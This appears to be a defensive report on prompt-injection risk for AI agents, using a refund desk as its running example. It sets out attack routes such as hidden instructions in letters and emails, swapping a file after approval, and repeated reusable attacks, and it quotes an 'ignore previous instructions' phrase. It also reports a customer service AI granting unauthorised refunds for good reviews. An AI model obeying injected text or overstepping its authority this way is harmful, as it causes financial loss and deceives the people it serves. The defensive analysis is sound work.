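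People are more likely to review requests carefully if they see few of them and have time to examine each one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it is substantial and arrives at a natural stopping point. The refund desk could let ordinary software settle small, routine claims and send the clerk only the 20 or so a day that matter most.

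The clerk also needs to see evidence that doesn't come from the model: the receipt, the sales record, the amount and where the money is going. She must be able to refuse a claim without missing a target for claims per hour. The company can test her with planted false claims, as it can test its monitoring. If she catches 14 of 100, it should treat her as a layer that misses 86% of false claims, whatever the written procedure requires.

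### Hard limits

Every layer so far depends on a person or a model judging correctly, and a hard limit restricts the damage when they don't. Suppose the payment program allows no refund above $200 and no more than $2,000 in refunds a day. If the model and the clerk both approve every false claim and the company notices after three days, it has lost at most $6,000. The daily limit is needed because a fraudster can get around the limit on each refund by splitting a large claim into many small ones. The agent must not be able to edit the payment settings, or it could remove both limits.

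Least privilege also limits damage by reducing what a deceived component can reach. Software can set an agent's permissions separately for each task.

One useful test is whether the same agent has three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If an agent has all three, an attacker can get it to fetch private records and send them out by hiding an instruction in a letter. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack. At the refund desk, the component that reads customers' letters could have no access to the customer file, or a program could restrict that component's outgoing messages to a few fixed replies.

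This test covers only stolen data, and passing it does not prevent other losses. To get a refund he isn't owed, a customer needs only an agent that reads his letter and can pay him. To guard against this, the company needs a payment cap and a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, enforces such restrictions throughout an agent's work. It gives the user's trusted request to one model, which writes a short program for the task. A separate model, with no tools, reads untrusted documents and extracts facts from them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each fact came from, and blocks any use that the rules forbid. For a refund, the program might read the claim, extract the order number and amount, look up the order and pay the customer's card. An instruction hidden in the claim to email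 the customer file would have no effect, because the program contains no such step and nothing in the claim can add one.

The letter can still change the extracted amount. If the program pays whatever amount the second model returns, a customer who paid $30 could claim $90. The program therefore has to limit the refund to the price in the company's own records. Kearns (2026) notes in *Why Trust Your Agent?* that CaMeL solved most of the tasks in a standard benchmark with provable security, but could complete fewer tasks as a result.

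### What separation of duties costs

Two small studies from 2026 measured what such restrictions achieve. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) divided control among a planner that drafts an action, a gate that approves or refuses it, an executor that runs approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the log. The tests assumed an attacker already controlled the agent and used 117 harmful commands, disguised in ways such as unusual spellings of a file's location. The final layer was a sandbox, an operating system feature that restricts which files a program can change.

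| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| The agent runs commands directly | 115 (98.3%) |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full separation of duties | 36 (30.8%) |
| Full separation of duties and a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

Each row of the table covers the same attacks, so the table gives the conditional rates the two-layer formula needs. The text gate let through 44% of the attacks that worked without it. The rest of the separation of duties let through 71% of the attacks that remained, and the sandbox let through 25% of the attacks that got past both. The sandbox therefore stopped a larger share of the attacks that reached it than the additional approval steps did. It restricts what a command does to files, so it can stop an action whose wording got it past the gate.

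The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). This happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate approved actions that the sandbox then blocked. A company could avoid some of these refusals by making the lists match.

Jing simulated the sandbox's decisions for these figures, then ran some of the attacks against a real sandbox. Of the 66 attacks that could test it, five (7.6%) took effect. This overall rate closely matches the simulation's, but partly by luck, because these were not the five attacks the simulation had predicted. Jing worked alone and used one Windows computer, and the results may not carry over to other systems.

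In an early version of the study's system, the gate checked a description of the action but not the file the agent would run, so the agent could get approval and then swap the file. Tying approval to the file's exact contents raised the block rate for tampering and similar attacks from 61% to 90%. Human approval has the same weakness, so a clerk's approval of a $40 refund protects the company only if nobody can change the amount or the recipient afterwards.

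Telling a model to ask for permission was much less effective. With that instruction alone, Claude Opus 5 permitted 90% of the disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them. However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent might approve its own request. The rates would probably be lower at a desk where a clerk answers those requests.

Separation of duties can also fail if agents approve each other's work. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that checking each agent's permissions separately misses what agents can do together. For example, a refund agent may have no access to the payment tool but still be able to write notes that a payment agent reads and obeys. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can write to something that another agent reads, then examining their combined powers. The theory has not yet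 been tested on real systems, but a company could draw such a map for a refund desk in an afternoon.

### The attack route that stayed open

Kearns compared two versions of an application that writes medical reports. In the original, one agent had every tool and all the data. In the redesign, several agents each had only the tools and data for their own part of the work. One program blocked any other tool call, and another screened incoming requests for suspicious text. Kearns tested both versions with five small, inexpensive models and invented patients.

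Attacks hidden in the reference material that the agents searched succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the redesign. For attacks in the free-text fields of patients' records, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. The redesign's effect also differed greatly by the attacker's goal. Attacks that aimed to steal data, misuse a tool or replace the report fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. But attacks that used instructions in a patient's record to make the agent report a different Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it.

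The redesign withheld the tools and data an attacker needed for the other goals. To change the diagnosis, the attacker needed only the report-writing agent, whose job was to read the record and state a diagnosis. In six trials, a fooled model tried to make a forbidden tool call and the program blocked it, so the restriction worked. But no restriction of that kind can block a false diagnosis while allowing a true one. Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy medical test results into the report after the model has finished, but has not tested this.

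At a refund desk, the equivalent attack is text that makes the model recommend an ordinary-sized refund for a false claim. Least privilege won't stop it, because the model has to be able to recommend refunds. The company needs a check that uses other evidence, such as its sales records or the returned kettle.

The redesign made reports more accurate, raising the share that met all of Kearns's criteria from 72.5% to 86.5%. It also added between 5 and 72 seconds to the median time per report, depending on the model and type of report. For most models, the cost per report rose by no more than 20%. Kearns scored the attacks alone, knew which version produced each result, and grouped them by goal after seeing the results. The contrast between goals is large enough to take seriously, but somebody should repeat the study with stronger models and attackers who adapt.

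### Defences in agents on the market

Most commercial agents seem to lack strong restrictions. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes a 2026 review by the AI Risk Quadrant project, which scored 100 agents already available to companies. The reviewers found the lethal trifecta in 98 of them. Only 11% combined a large attack surface (many ways for an attacker to reach the agent) with strong defences. The finding is a little less alarming than the headline suggests, because the 11% excludes any well-defended agents with a small attack surface.

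The reviewers found independent public evidence for only 17% of the defences they credited to agents. The other 83% may exist, but a buyer would have to rely on the vendor's claims. In 38% of the agents, an irreversible action could finish before any monitoring could respond, so a log would help the company investigate a loss but not prevent it.

According to the review, sandboxing cuts an agent's residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and stronger isolation in a separate cloud environment or container cuts it by a factor of about six. These factors come from the project's scoring system, not from counts of attacks, so a risk owner should not divide an expected loss by them. In the review, the same product can also score very differently depending on how the customer sets it up, so the refund company has to examine its own installation as well as the vendor's documents.

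### Tracing each cause through the layers

A company can use this without a precise value for β. It can list its layers, write down what would defeat each one, and then work out which other layers the same cause would defeat. The table below shows this for a refund desk with two models, a clerk and a payment cap.

| Cause | First model | Second model | Clerk | Payment cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilfully forged receipt | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Holds |
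| Hidden instruction in the letter | May fail | May fail if it reads the letter | Fails if she sees only the model's summary | Holds |
| Backlog before a holiday | Holds | Holds | Probably fails | Holds |
| Wrong price in the sales records | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Stolen administrator password | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Fails |

The product rule would mislead wherever a row has several failures. The company can then estimate the loss from each cause separately and add the results. Suppose it expects 100 skilfully forged receipts a year, each for $100. The models miss 40% of them, and the clerk misses half of what the models miss, so about 20 get through, at a cost of $2,000 a year. Suppose also that once in 50 years an intruder steals the administrator's password, removes the payment cap and takes $500,000. The theft is far less likely than a forged receipt getting through,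 but its expected cost is $10,000 a year, five times as much.

A third model might reduce the first loss by a few hundred dollars and the second not at all. If the company's bank enforced a daily limit of $20,000 that the administrator could not change, and the company noticed the theft within two days, the intruder could take at most $40,000. The expected cost of a stolen password would then fall from $10,000 to $800 a year.

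## Comparing an employee with an AI component in the same job

A payment cap limits the loss whether a fraudster deceives a clerk or an AI model. Some developers conclude that a company should manage its AI components much as it manages its staff. Critics reply that a language model fails in ways that no sensible employee would, and that the comparison makes companies careless.

### The case for the same controls

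In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare an AI agent to a customer support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Both act for an employer while dealing with outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer expects that somebody will eventually mislead the worker, so besides giving her rules, it uses ordinary software to limit what any one customer can receive and to flag suspected phishing emails. Shadwell and Spânu recommend asking what controls a person in the same position should have, then applying those controls to the model.

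The argument for comparing an AI component with an employee rests on a change in prompt injection attacks. Early ones were often bare commands, such as an instruction to AI agents inserted in a Wikipedia article. Newer ones look like office mail. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email about a restructuring that asked the reader to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. It worked 50% of the time in a test with one particular user request. Filters usually miss such messages because they would have to recognise that a plausible business email is false, often without the facts needed to tell. A new employee might have the same difficulty.

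OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers see the agents' weaknesses as familiar. But its advice doesn't depend on agents being as reliable as people, because it aims to limit the harm when a deception succeeds. The advice also gives a sensible minimum for controls. If the refund company would not let a new clerk pay $5,000 without a second approval, it has no obvious reason to let a model do so. The objections are mostly about whether this minimum is enough.

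### Is a 99% defence good enough?

Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that, because no security measure is perfect, a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. His counterexample is SQL injection, a database weakness that programmers can prevent completely. A programmer who applies the fix wrongly can correct the mistake and restore full protection. Willison thinks nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe if this defence were only 99% effective.

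His standard would also rule out human staff if it were applied to every part of a system. At UC San Diego Health, even the least successful fake message fooled 1.8% of recipients. Teaching a clerk to recognise one fraud doesn't protect her from the next, just as blocking one hidden instruction leaves a model open to others. Companies still employ clerks despite this risk, and at least some of them are not reckless to do so.

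The SQL example shows how much depends on the number of attempts. An attacker can send a database 500 requests in seconds, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly get past a defence that stops 99% of them. If he telephoned the same clerk 500 times, she would probably call the police. A model that automatically answers every letter is more like the database than the clerk, unless the company limits how often each customer can write.

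Willison's standard is also reasonable for some controls, such as a payment cap, which works every time if it is set correctly. A risk owner can therefore insist on a hard limit to prevent any loss the company could not survive, and rely on judgement that is right 99% of the time for small purchases such as a $40 kettle.

### The "inherently confusable" deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less access tricks into using its access for them. Programmers can normally fix the flaw that makes this possible. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks they have no such fix. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

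Fraudsters can confuse clerks too, but seldom by putting false instructions in a customer's letter. If a letter says "the manager has ordered you to approve this claim", the clerk still knows that a customer wrote it. To pose as the manager, the fraudster needs another channel, such as the telephone, which the company can protect by requiring clerks to call back. A model receives the company's instructions and the customer's letter as one text and may mistake one for the other, so controls designed for a person can be too weak for a model.

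David C reports a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Companies don't restrict clerks this way, and a clerk who reads customers' letters all day keeps access to the customer file. Under the rule, a model reading a customer's letter could look up that customer's own order and draft a recommendation, but it could not approve the refund, because customers can't approve their own refunds.

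The advice to rule out some uses applies to people too. If one wrong approval could bankrupt the company, the approval should not depend on a single clerk's judgement either. A company will have to rule out more uses for the model than for the clerk, because anyone who can supply text that the model reads may be able to give it instructions.

### Context and the habit of stopping

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, opens with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would obey. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to people's instincts about what is normal, habits learned from dealing with others, and workplace procedures. People also pause when something feels wrong, and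 may ask the boss. Schneier and Raghavan call language models "far more gullible than people" and argue that they reduce all this context to text and tend to answer when they should admit ignorance.

Schneier and Raghavan's own essay includes a case in which people's sense of context failed. Over several years, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees, using long phone calls that gradually built up a false context. Schneier and Raghavan accept that people are fooled all the time, so their claim is about how often and how easily it happens.

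They also accept that developers could fix some of the faults. They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, and the missing pause to engineering. Some agents already stop and ask the user before certain actions, such as accepting terms of service. However, stopping before listed actions doesn't require the agent to notice that a request is odd, so it could still pay a strange refund if nobody had put refunds on the list.

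Later results weaken the claim about gullibility for some models. According to figures reproduced by Schneier on Security from benchmark results Anthropic published in July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Any general statement about how gullible AI is will therefore be wrong for some products on the market.

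The arguments of Willison and David C still hold, because the attack success rate is still 2.0% and nobody has shown that Opus 5 enforces a boundary between instructions and documents. The residual risk is smaller, however, and may now be low enough to accept for more tasks. The benchmark can't show whether it is lower than the risk from a clerk, because no people took the test.

### People and agents on the same web pages

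The most direct comparisons use dark patterns, which are web page designs that steer users into choices they don't want, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Dark patterns are milder than a targeted attack, but researchers can show the same page to a person and an AI agent.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared six agents with people on 600 tasks using generated pages and 100 using pages saved from real websites. In a typical task, an agent had to buy flowers from a page with premium delivery already selected. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and built 313 tasks around them. Five agents attempted the tasks, and 29 people each attempted 10 to 20. Most of the people believed the patterns came from the websites themselves.

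| Pages | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pages (Cuvin and colleagues) | 31% of tasks | 60% to 79% |
| Saved real pages (Cuvin and colleagues) | 33% | 55% to 71% |
| Live sites with inserted patterns (Guo and colleagues) | 33% | 32% to 38% |

People went wrong about a third of the time in both experiments, but the results for agents conflict. Both experiments included GPT-5, and dark patterns steered it in 71% of the generated tasks and 32% of the live ones, so the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict. The experiments also used different software around the model and different pages. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent try each generated page, then used the result to make the pattern harder to avoid, which adapted the pages to agents' weaknesses but not to people's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was nearly as large on the saved real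 pages.

The effect of fake signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, depended on the test setting. They steered people 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94% of the time in the generated tasks, but steered both less than 10% of the time on the live sites.

Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between people and agents overall. The study included only 29 people, with a median age of 25, so this doesn't prove that people and agents are equally careful. When OpenAI's agent asked for confirmation, the researchers had another model answer, and that model approved every request for permission. A careful user might have refused, so the result for OpenAI's agent may be too pessimistic.

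In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why people and AI agents fail. They tested six agents and 22 people on 16 dark patterns. People working alone avoided each pattern about 72% of the time on average. The most cautious agent, OpenAI's Operator, avoided 11 of the 16 and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

People and agents often failed on the same patterns, such as default settings that share data. People apparently failed because they skimmed the page or followed habit, and agents because they put finishing the task first. When a page added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of people noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7 mentioned the duplicate in its written reasoning but went to the checkout anyway. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's point about the missing pause, at least for that model.

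When an agent stops to ask, its safety depends on the answer it gets. In another part of the study, participants watched recordings of Operator and could stop it. They avoided more of the manipulation in 10 of the 16 tasks, often because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at what the agent had chosen.

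All three experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced, so a company should not use the measured rates when deciding on a current model. It also cannot assume that newer models do better, because Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models, and those that reasoned for longer, were easier to steer.

### Phishing messages written for agents

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, as agents that managed an inbox and chose what to do with each message. The agents caught every phishing email from a set of public collections, some of them about 20 years old, and complied with none.

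No group of employees in the trials above did that well. But when Tan and colleagues adapted the emails to each agent's responses, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still resisted them, while the other four agents became much less safe. In a separate test on nine other agents, emails written following a single set of instructions got past four of them more than 90% of the time. Those four also complied with over 45% of the malicious requests.

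The agents were better at catching messages that stressed authority or urgency, the focus of most staff training, than messages that seemed to continue work already under way. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appearance of continuing work with authority or urgency, the two agents they tested caught every message. This counts against Schneier and Raghavan's claim that models regularly fall for false urgency, although Cuvin and colleagues found that urgency steered older agents more than people. A company that tests its email agent only with urgent messages from a fake boss may therefore miss the agent's main weakness.

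The reported fractions suggest that each batch contained only about a dozen phishing emails. A perfect score on 12 emails is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The study recorded only the agents' choices and draft replies. No people received the adapted messages, so we don't know whether a clerk would have resisted them better.

Some comparisons between people and agents mislead because the conditions differ. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time when researchers deliberately make their standing instructions as harmful as possible. It also cites rates of about 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations, which were run in ordinary workplaces. A fair human equivalent of the agent test would be an office whose managers had written the worst possible rules for handling email. The result is still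 a useful warning to companies about how they write an agent's instructions.

### Deterrence and liability

Butler Lampson argued that security outside computing depends more on punishment than on locks. In *Computer security in the real world* (2004), he added that network attackers are hard to find, let alone punish. An earlier version of the paper describes a thief who weighs his gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it.

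Suppose a clerk could steal $14,000 through false refunds and would lose $60,000 in wages and legal costs if caught. With a 30% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $18,000, which is more than she would gain. If the chance falls to 20%, her expected loss is $12,000 and the theft becomes profitable. The company can therefore make theft less attractive by improving its audits, even if she could still steal.

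Deterrence can't restrain a model, which has no wages or liberty to lose. But the company needs deterrence mainly against dishonesty, and a model gains nothing by stealing the $14,000, so the model has the advantage on this point when the main danger is theft by staff. Deterrence also does little to help with a clerk who sincerely believes a forged receipt.

An organisation is safer with a claims clerk than with an AI model when an outside fraudster needs an accomplice. The fraudster has to find a clerk, pay her and risk that she will report him, whereas he can try to manipulate a model just by writing a letter that it will process. He faces the same punishment in both cases, and if he files his claim online, he is equally hard to find.

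A company can dismiss or sue a clerk, but it's unlikely to recover a large loss from her wages. Customers will usually hold the company responsible whether a clerk or an AI made the mistake, as a passenger did when Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information. Nobody can discipline a model, so if one replaces the clerk, the company needs to make a named manager personally responsible for what it does.

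### Copies, attempts and speed

Ten copies of one model share the same weaknesses, unlike ten clerks, who have different habits and suspicions. Suppose a forged letter would fool one clerk in ten, and a fraudster files 100 claims with it. If the desk assigns the claims to clerks at random, it pays about ten of them. Now suppose a single model handles all the claims and has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to the letter. If it treats similar letters alike, the desk pays either all 100 claims or none. The average is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that the desk pays all 100.

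Changing to another model may not help, because different models often make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that emails adapted to one agent also worked on some others. One advantage of identical copies is that a successful repair protects them all at once. Ten clerks would each have to take the training, and the hospital trial suggests that few would finish it.

The model is also at a disadvantage because a fraudster can make more attempts against it. He can rent the same model from its developer and practise on it privately until he finds a letter that works, which he can't do with the clerk. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so failed requests to a company's tools can give early warning. The company gets no such warning if the fraudster practises elsewhere. It can still make each attempt more expensive by allowing only one claim per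 delivered order, so that every new attempt requires another purchase.

Lampson gives speed as one reason computer security is hard, because computers can do a lot of damage fast. Suppose a deceived clerk approves 20 false refund claims an hour at $50 each. The company loses $8,000 in an eight-hour day. A model that approves 2,000 an hour would lose $800,000 in the same time. Capping total refunds at $8,000 a day would limit the model's worst daily loss to the same amount as the clerk's, which removes most of the disadvantage of its speed.

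### Testing, logging and changes of model

The company can test a model far more thoroughly than a clerk before giving it any authority. It can run thousands of old claims through the model overnight, change one detail and run them again. A clerk would get tired, remember the earlier answers and probably realise she was being tested. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a person completed at most 20 of the 313 tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, while the agents could attempt all of them.

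This advantage depends on the quality of the test. Tan and colleagues' agents scored perfectly until somebody adapted the messages. The features that make a model easy for the company to test also help a fraudster test it.

A model's work can also be logged more fully than an employee's. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every use of its tools. Few employees would accept such close surveillance, and it wouldn't capture what they were thinking. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what mattered, but the record of its actions can be complete. However, the log creates a second copy of customers' data, which the company has to protect.

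However, Noyan, whose study of permissions appears below, warns that a provider's update can change how a rented model behaves without the customer's knowledge or consent. Clerks also change, since they get bored, fall ill or leave, but a company normally knows when it has hired a new one. The company can reduce the problem by renting a fixed version of the model or running its own copy. If it can do neither, it may be relying on last month's test of a model it no longer uses.

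### Permissions for each task

Companies rarely apply least privilege to staff task by task, because somebody would have to change each person's permissions many times a day. They give access by role, so a refund clerk has all the access that refund clerks ever need. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can choose the agent's permissions for that task before the agent starts.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much difference this makes. The study used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. The starting point was an agent with all 15 permissions for every task.

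Limiting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that read each task description and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%. Agents at a company that already limits access by role don't start with all 15 permissions, so the relevant figure there is the share of the remaining exposure that the model removed, which was about 78%.

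Some of that reduction came from removing permissions the agent needed. In the combined system, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one necessary permission and would have failed or required a person's help. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should leave out a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

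The 100 tasks were also all legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the system performs under attack. Noyan notes that the model choosing the permissions will grant too many if an attacker can alter the task description. A refund desk should therefore have its own software write the description from the order number, and never copy text from the customer's letter. Refund claims are so alike that a short fixed list of permissions would probably work as well as a prediction for each claim. Setting permissions for each task is an advantage of agents over staff, but it helps most in jobs with varied tasks, where mistakes in choosing permissions are also most likely.

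### A like-for-like comparison

A company choosing between a clerk and a model for its own claims desk should give both the same task. It can take a random sample of old claims, add false ones, and give both the same receipts and sales records. It should count the honest claims each refuses as well as the false claims each approves, since either could avoid approving false claims by refusing every claim.

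The clerk and the model should also face attackers with the same skill, time and information, and the testers should look equally hard for weaknesses in each. The letters can differ, because one designed to confuse a model may look absurd to a clerk. The testers should report ordinary false claims separately from those adapted to the clerk or the model, because the company may receive very different numbers of each kind.

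Finally, the clerk and the AI component should work under the same surrounding controls, including the payment cap and the rule that refunds go only to the original card. Otherwise an evaluator might credit the clerk with protection that came from the cap. The table below uses invented results, with a loss of $50 for each false refund and 300 ordinary false claims a year.

| Measure | Clerk | Model |
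|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false claims approved | 15% | 8% |
| Adapted false claims approved | 20% | 50% |
| Expected yearly loss with 20 adapted claims | $2,450 | $1,700 |
| Expected yearly loss with 200 adapted claims | $4,250 | $6,200 |
| Worst day without a daily cap | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Worst day with an $8,000 cap | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The model has a lower expected loss than the clerk if the desk receives fewer than 70 adapted claims a year, and a higher one if it receives more. The company doesn't need an exact forecast if it is confident that the number will stay well below 70. But a model that pays half of all adapted claims gives fraudsters a reason to send more.

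The comparison needs a large enough sample. If the clerk and the model each judged only 50 ordinary false claims, a difference between 15% and 8% could easily be due to chance. With 200 each, the same difference would be fairly good evidence that the model does better on such claims.

The worst case needs a separate entry for each kind of loss, because the payment cap does not limit losses involving the customer file. A model that can search the whole file has a larger worst case for those losses than a clerk does, but restricting its access to the order named in the claim would remove most of the difference.

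After this test, the company can run a second one in which the model and the clerk each have the best practical controls. The model might have permissions set for each task and a complete log, while the clerk might have a call-back rule and fewer claims to review. The first test shows which has better judgement under equal conditions, but the company should base its decision on the second because it will run the desk with those controls.

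## A worked decision: who should approve refunds

Suppose a firm has to decide whether clerks or an AI component should approve refunds. All the inputs are fictional, though published evidence gives some idea of how realistic a few of them are. The firm is larger than the refund company in earlier examples and has its own limits.

The firm gets 200,000 refund requests a year. In 2,000 of them, the customer tries to manipulate the desk into paying a refund he isn't owed, and each success costs $200. The firm will not accept an expected loss above $25,000 a year or a loss above $50,000 in any one event. The comparison leaves out wages and service quality, so it shows which arrangements meet these limits but not which is the best value.

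### Clerks

The clerks approve 5% of the manipulative requests, which costs 2,000 × 5% × $200, or $20,000 a year. About once every 20 years, the firm also hires a dishonest clerk who takes $2,000 every working day for 60 days before anyone notices. That event costs $120,000, or an average of $6,000 a year. The expected loss is therefore $26,000 a year, and the existing arrangement breaks both limits.

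The firm could have a manager review each clerk's refunds every week. If the first review after a theft begins always finds it, a clerk can steal for at most five days and take up to $10,000. The average cost of theft falls to $500 a year and the total cost to $20,500, which is within both limits.

A real review may not work that well. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $84,000 in organisations with management review, 55% less than the $186,000 in those without it. Cutting the $120,000 theft by 55% would leave a loss of $54,000, which still exceeds the event limit. The 55% is only a rough guide, because the organisations surveyed may have reviewed their accounts less than once a week and differed in other ways. However, the theft takes 25 working days to reach $50,000, which gives the manager five chances to find it.

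The fictional thief also steals unusually fast, taking about $42,000 a month, while the median fraud by an ordinary employee in the survey cost $6,300 a month. If he took only $14,000 in total, the survey's median for false refunds and similar schemes, even the existing arrangement would meet both limits. But the event limit is meant for bad cases, and a quarter of the 26 such schemes for which ACFE gives a fuller breakdown caused losses of about $51,000 or more, so the firm should keep the review.

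### An AI component with no limit on refunds

The AI component approves 0.2% of the manipulative requests, which matches the success rate of single attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's published benchmark. Four requests succeed each year, costing $800 in total.

In one year in five, however, somebody finds an attack that works and repeats it 500 times an hour for six hours. Half of the attempts succeed, so the firm loses 500 × 6 × 50% × $200, or $300,000. The attack adds an average of $60,000 a year, bringing the expected annual loss to $60,800, and puts the firm over both limits.

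Published tests make it plausible that a single attack would work many times. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one reused attack succeeded on 45% to 58% of the forbidden behaviours tested on three Google models, and on 33% of those tested on two models from other developers. Those models are now old, but in their more recent competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. These figures measure how well an attack carries over to a different task or model. An attack repeated on the same desk might work almost every time, which would double the loss to $600,000.

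If the firm allows only one claim per order, a lone fraudster would need 3,000 orders to make 3,000 claims. But if someone posted the trick on a popular forum, thousands of customers could use it on orders they already had.

The firm might think that one year in five is too pessimistic. If p is the yearly probability of a repeated attack, the AI component has the same expected loss as the reviewed clerks when:

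$800 + $300,000 × p = $20,500

This gives a p of about 6.6%, or one year in 15. If repeated attacks are rarer than that, the AI component has the lower expected loss. It still breaks the event limit, because a single attack would cost six times the $50,000 maximum. To stay within that maximum without a hard limit, somebody would have to notice and stop the attack within an hour.

### An AI component with an hourly limit

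The firm could instead have its payment software stop automatic refunds when they reach $5,000 in any hour, until a person restarts them. The repeated attack would reach $5,000 in about six minutes. If the person then investigates and blocks the attack, it costs at most $5,000, or an average of $1,000 a year, and the expected loss is $1,800.

If the person restarts refunds every hour without looking, the firm loses $5,000 in each of the six hours. The event then costs $30,000 and the expected loss is $6,800 a year.

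| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Largest event | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, as now | $26,000 | $120,000 | No, breaks both |
| Clerks with a weekly review | $20,500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| AI with no limit | $60,800 | $300,000 | No, breaks both |
| AI with an hourly limit | $1,800 | $5,000 | Yes |
| AI with an hourly limit, restarted without looking | $6,800 | $30,000 | Yes |

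With the hourly limit in place, it hardly matters whether the attacker makes 500 or 5,000 attempts an hour, or whether half or all of them succeed. The firm therefore doesn't have to estimate those numbers, which it has no good way to do.

The $30,000 figure holds only if the hourly total carries over after a restart. If restarting resets the total to zero, a person who clicks "restart" every six minutes will let the attacker take the full $300,000. The software must therefore keep the total, which limits the loss to $5,000 an hour however many restarts there are. An attack that lasted longer than ten hours would still break the event limit if nobody looked. Requiring a second person to approve any further restart on the same day would make this less likely.

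The limit also has to be high enough to cover honest refunds. The firm gets about 23 requests an hour, averaged over day and night. If a typical refund is $50, honest refunds come to at most about $1,140 an hour. After Christmas, requests might increase fivefold, which would push honest refunds alone above $5,000 an hour. Staff who see several false alarms in a week will probably begin to restart refunds without checking, just as users of coding agents come to approve requests out of habit. The firm could set a higher limit for the busy weeks in advance, as long as the worst event stays below $50,000.

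A patient fraudster could stay under the hourly limit. If honest refunds total $1,140 an hour, he can take another $3,000 an hour without triggering it, and will reach $50,000 in about 17 hours. The AI component might also overpay slowly with no attacker involved. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which relays a CNBC report, mentions a customer service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. The anecdote is second-hand and gives no figures, but an hourly limit would be a poor defence against such behaviour.

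The firm therefore needs a daily limit as well. Honest refunds average about $27,400 a day, so a daily limit of $40,000 would let a fraudster take about $12,600 on an average day. Someone would then have to compare refunds with returned goods at least every three days to keep the loss below $50,000.

### Changing the uncertain inputs

The table below shows how far each input can rise, with the others held fixed, before the expected loss reaches $25,000 a year. It covers the two arrangements that met both limits.

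| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the loss reaches $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerks with a weekly review** | | |
| Manipulative requests approved | 5% | 6.1% |
| Manipulative requests per year | 2,000 | 2,450 |
| Thefts by clerks | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 2 years |
| **AI with an hourly limit** | | |
| Manipulative requests approved | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| Manipulative requests per year | 2,000 | 60,000 |
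| Repeated attacks | 1 in 5 years | almost 5 a year |

The AI component's 0.2% approval rate is the least certain number in the case, because it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and a customer at a refund desk can change their argument in response to the component's replies. The component seems to have far more room for error because this rate could rise thirtyfold, but that margin is calculated from the same uncertain number.

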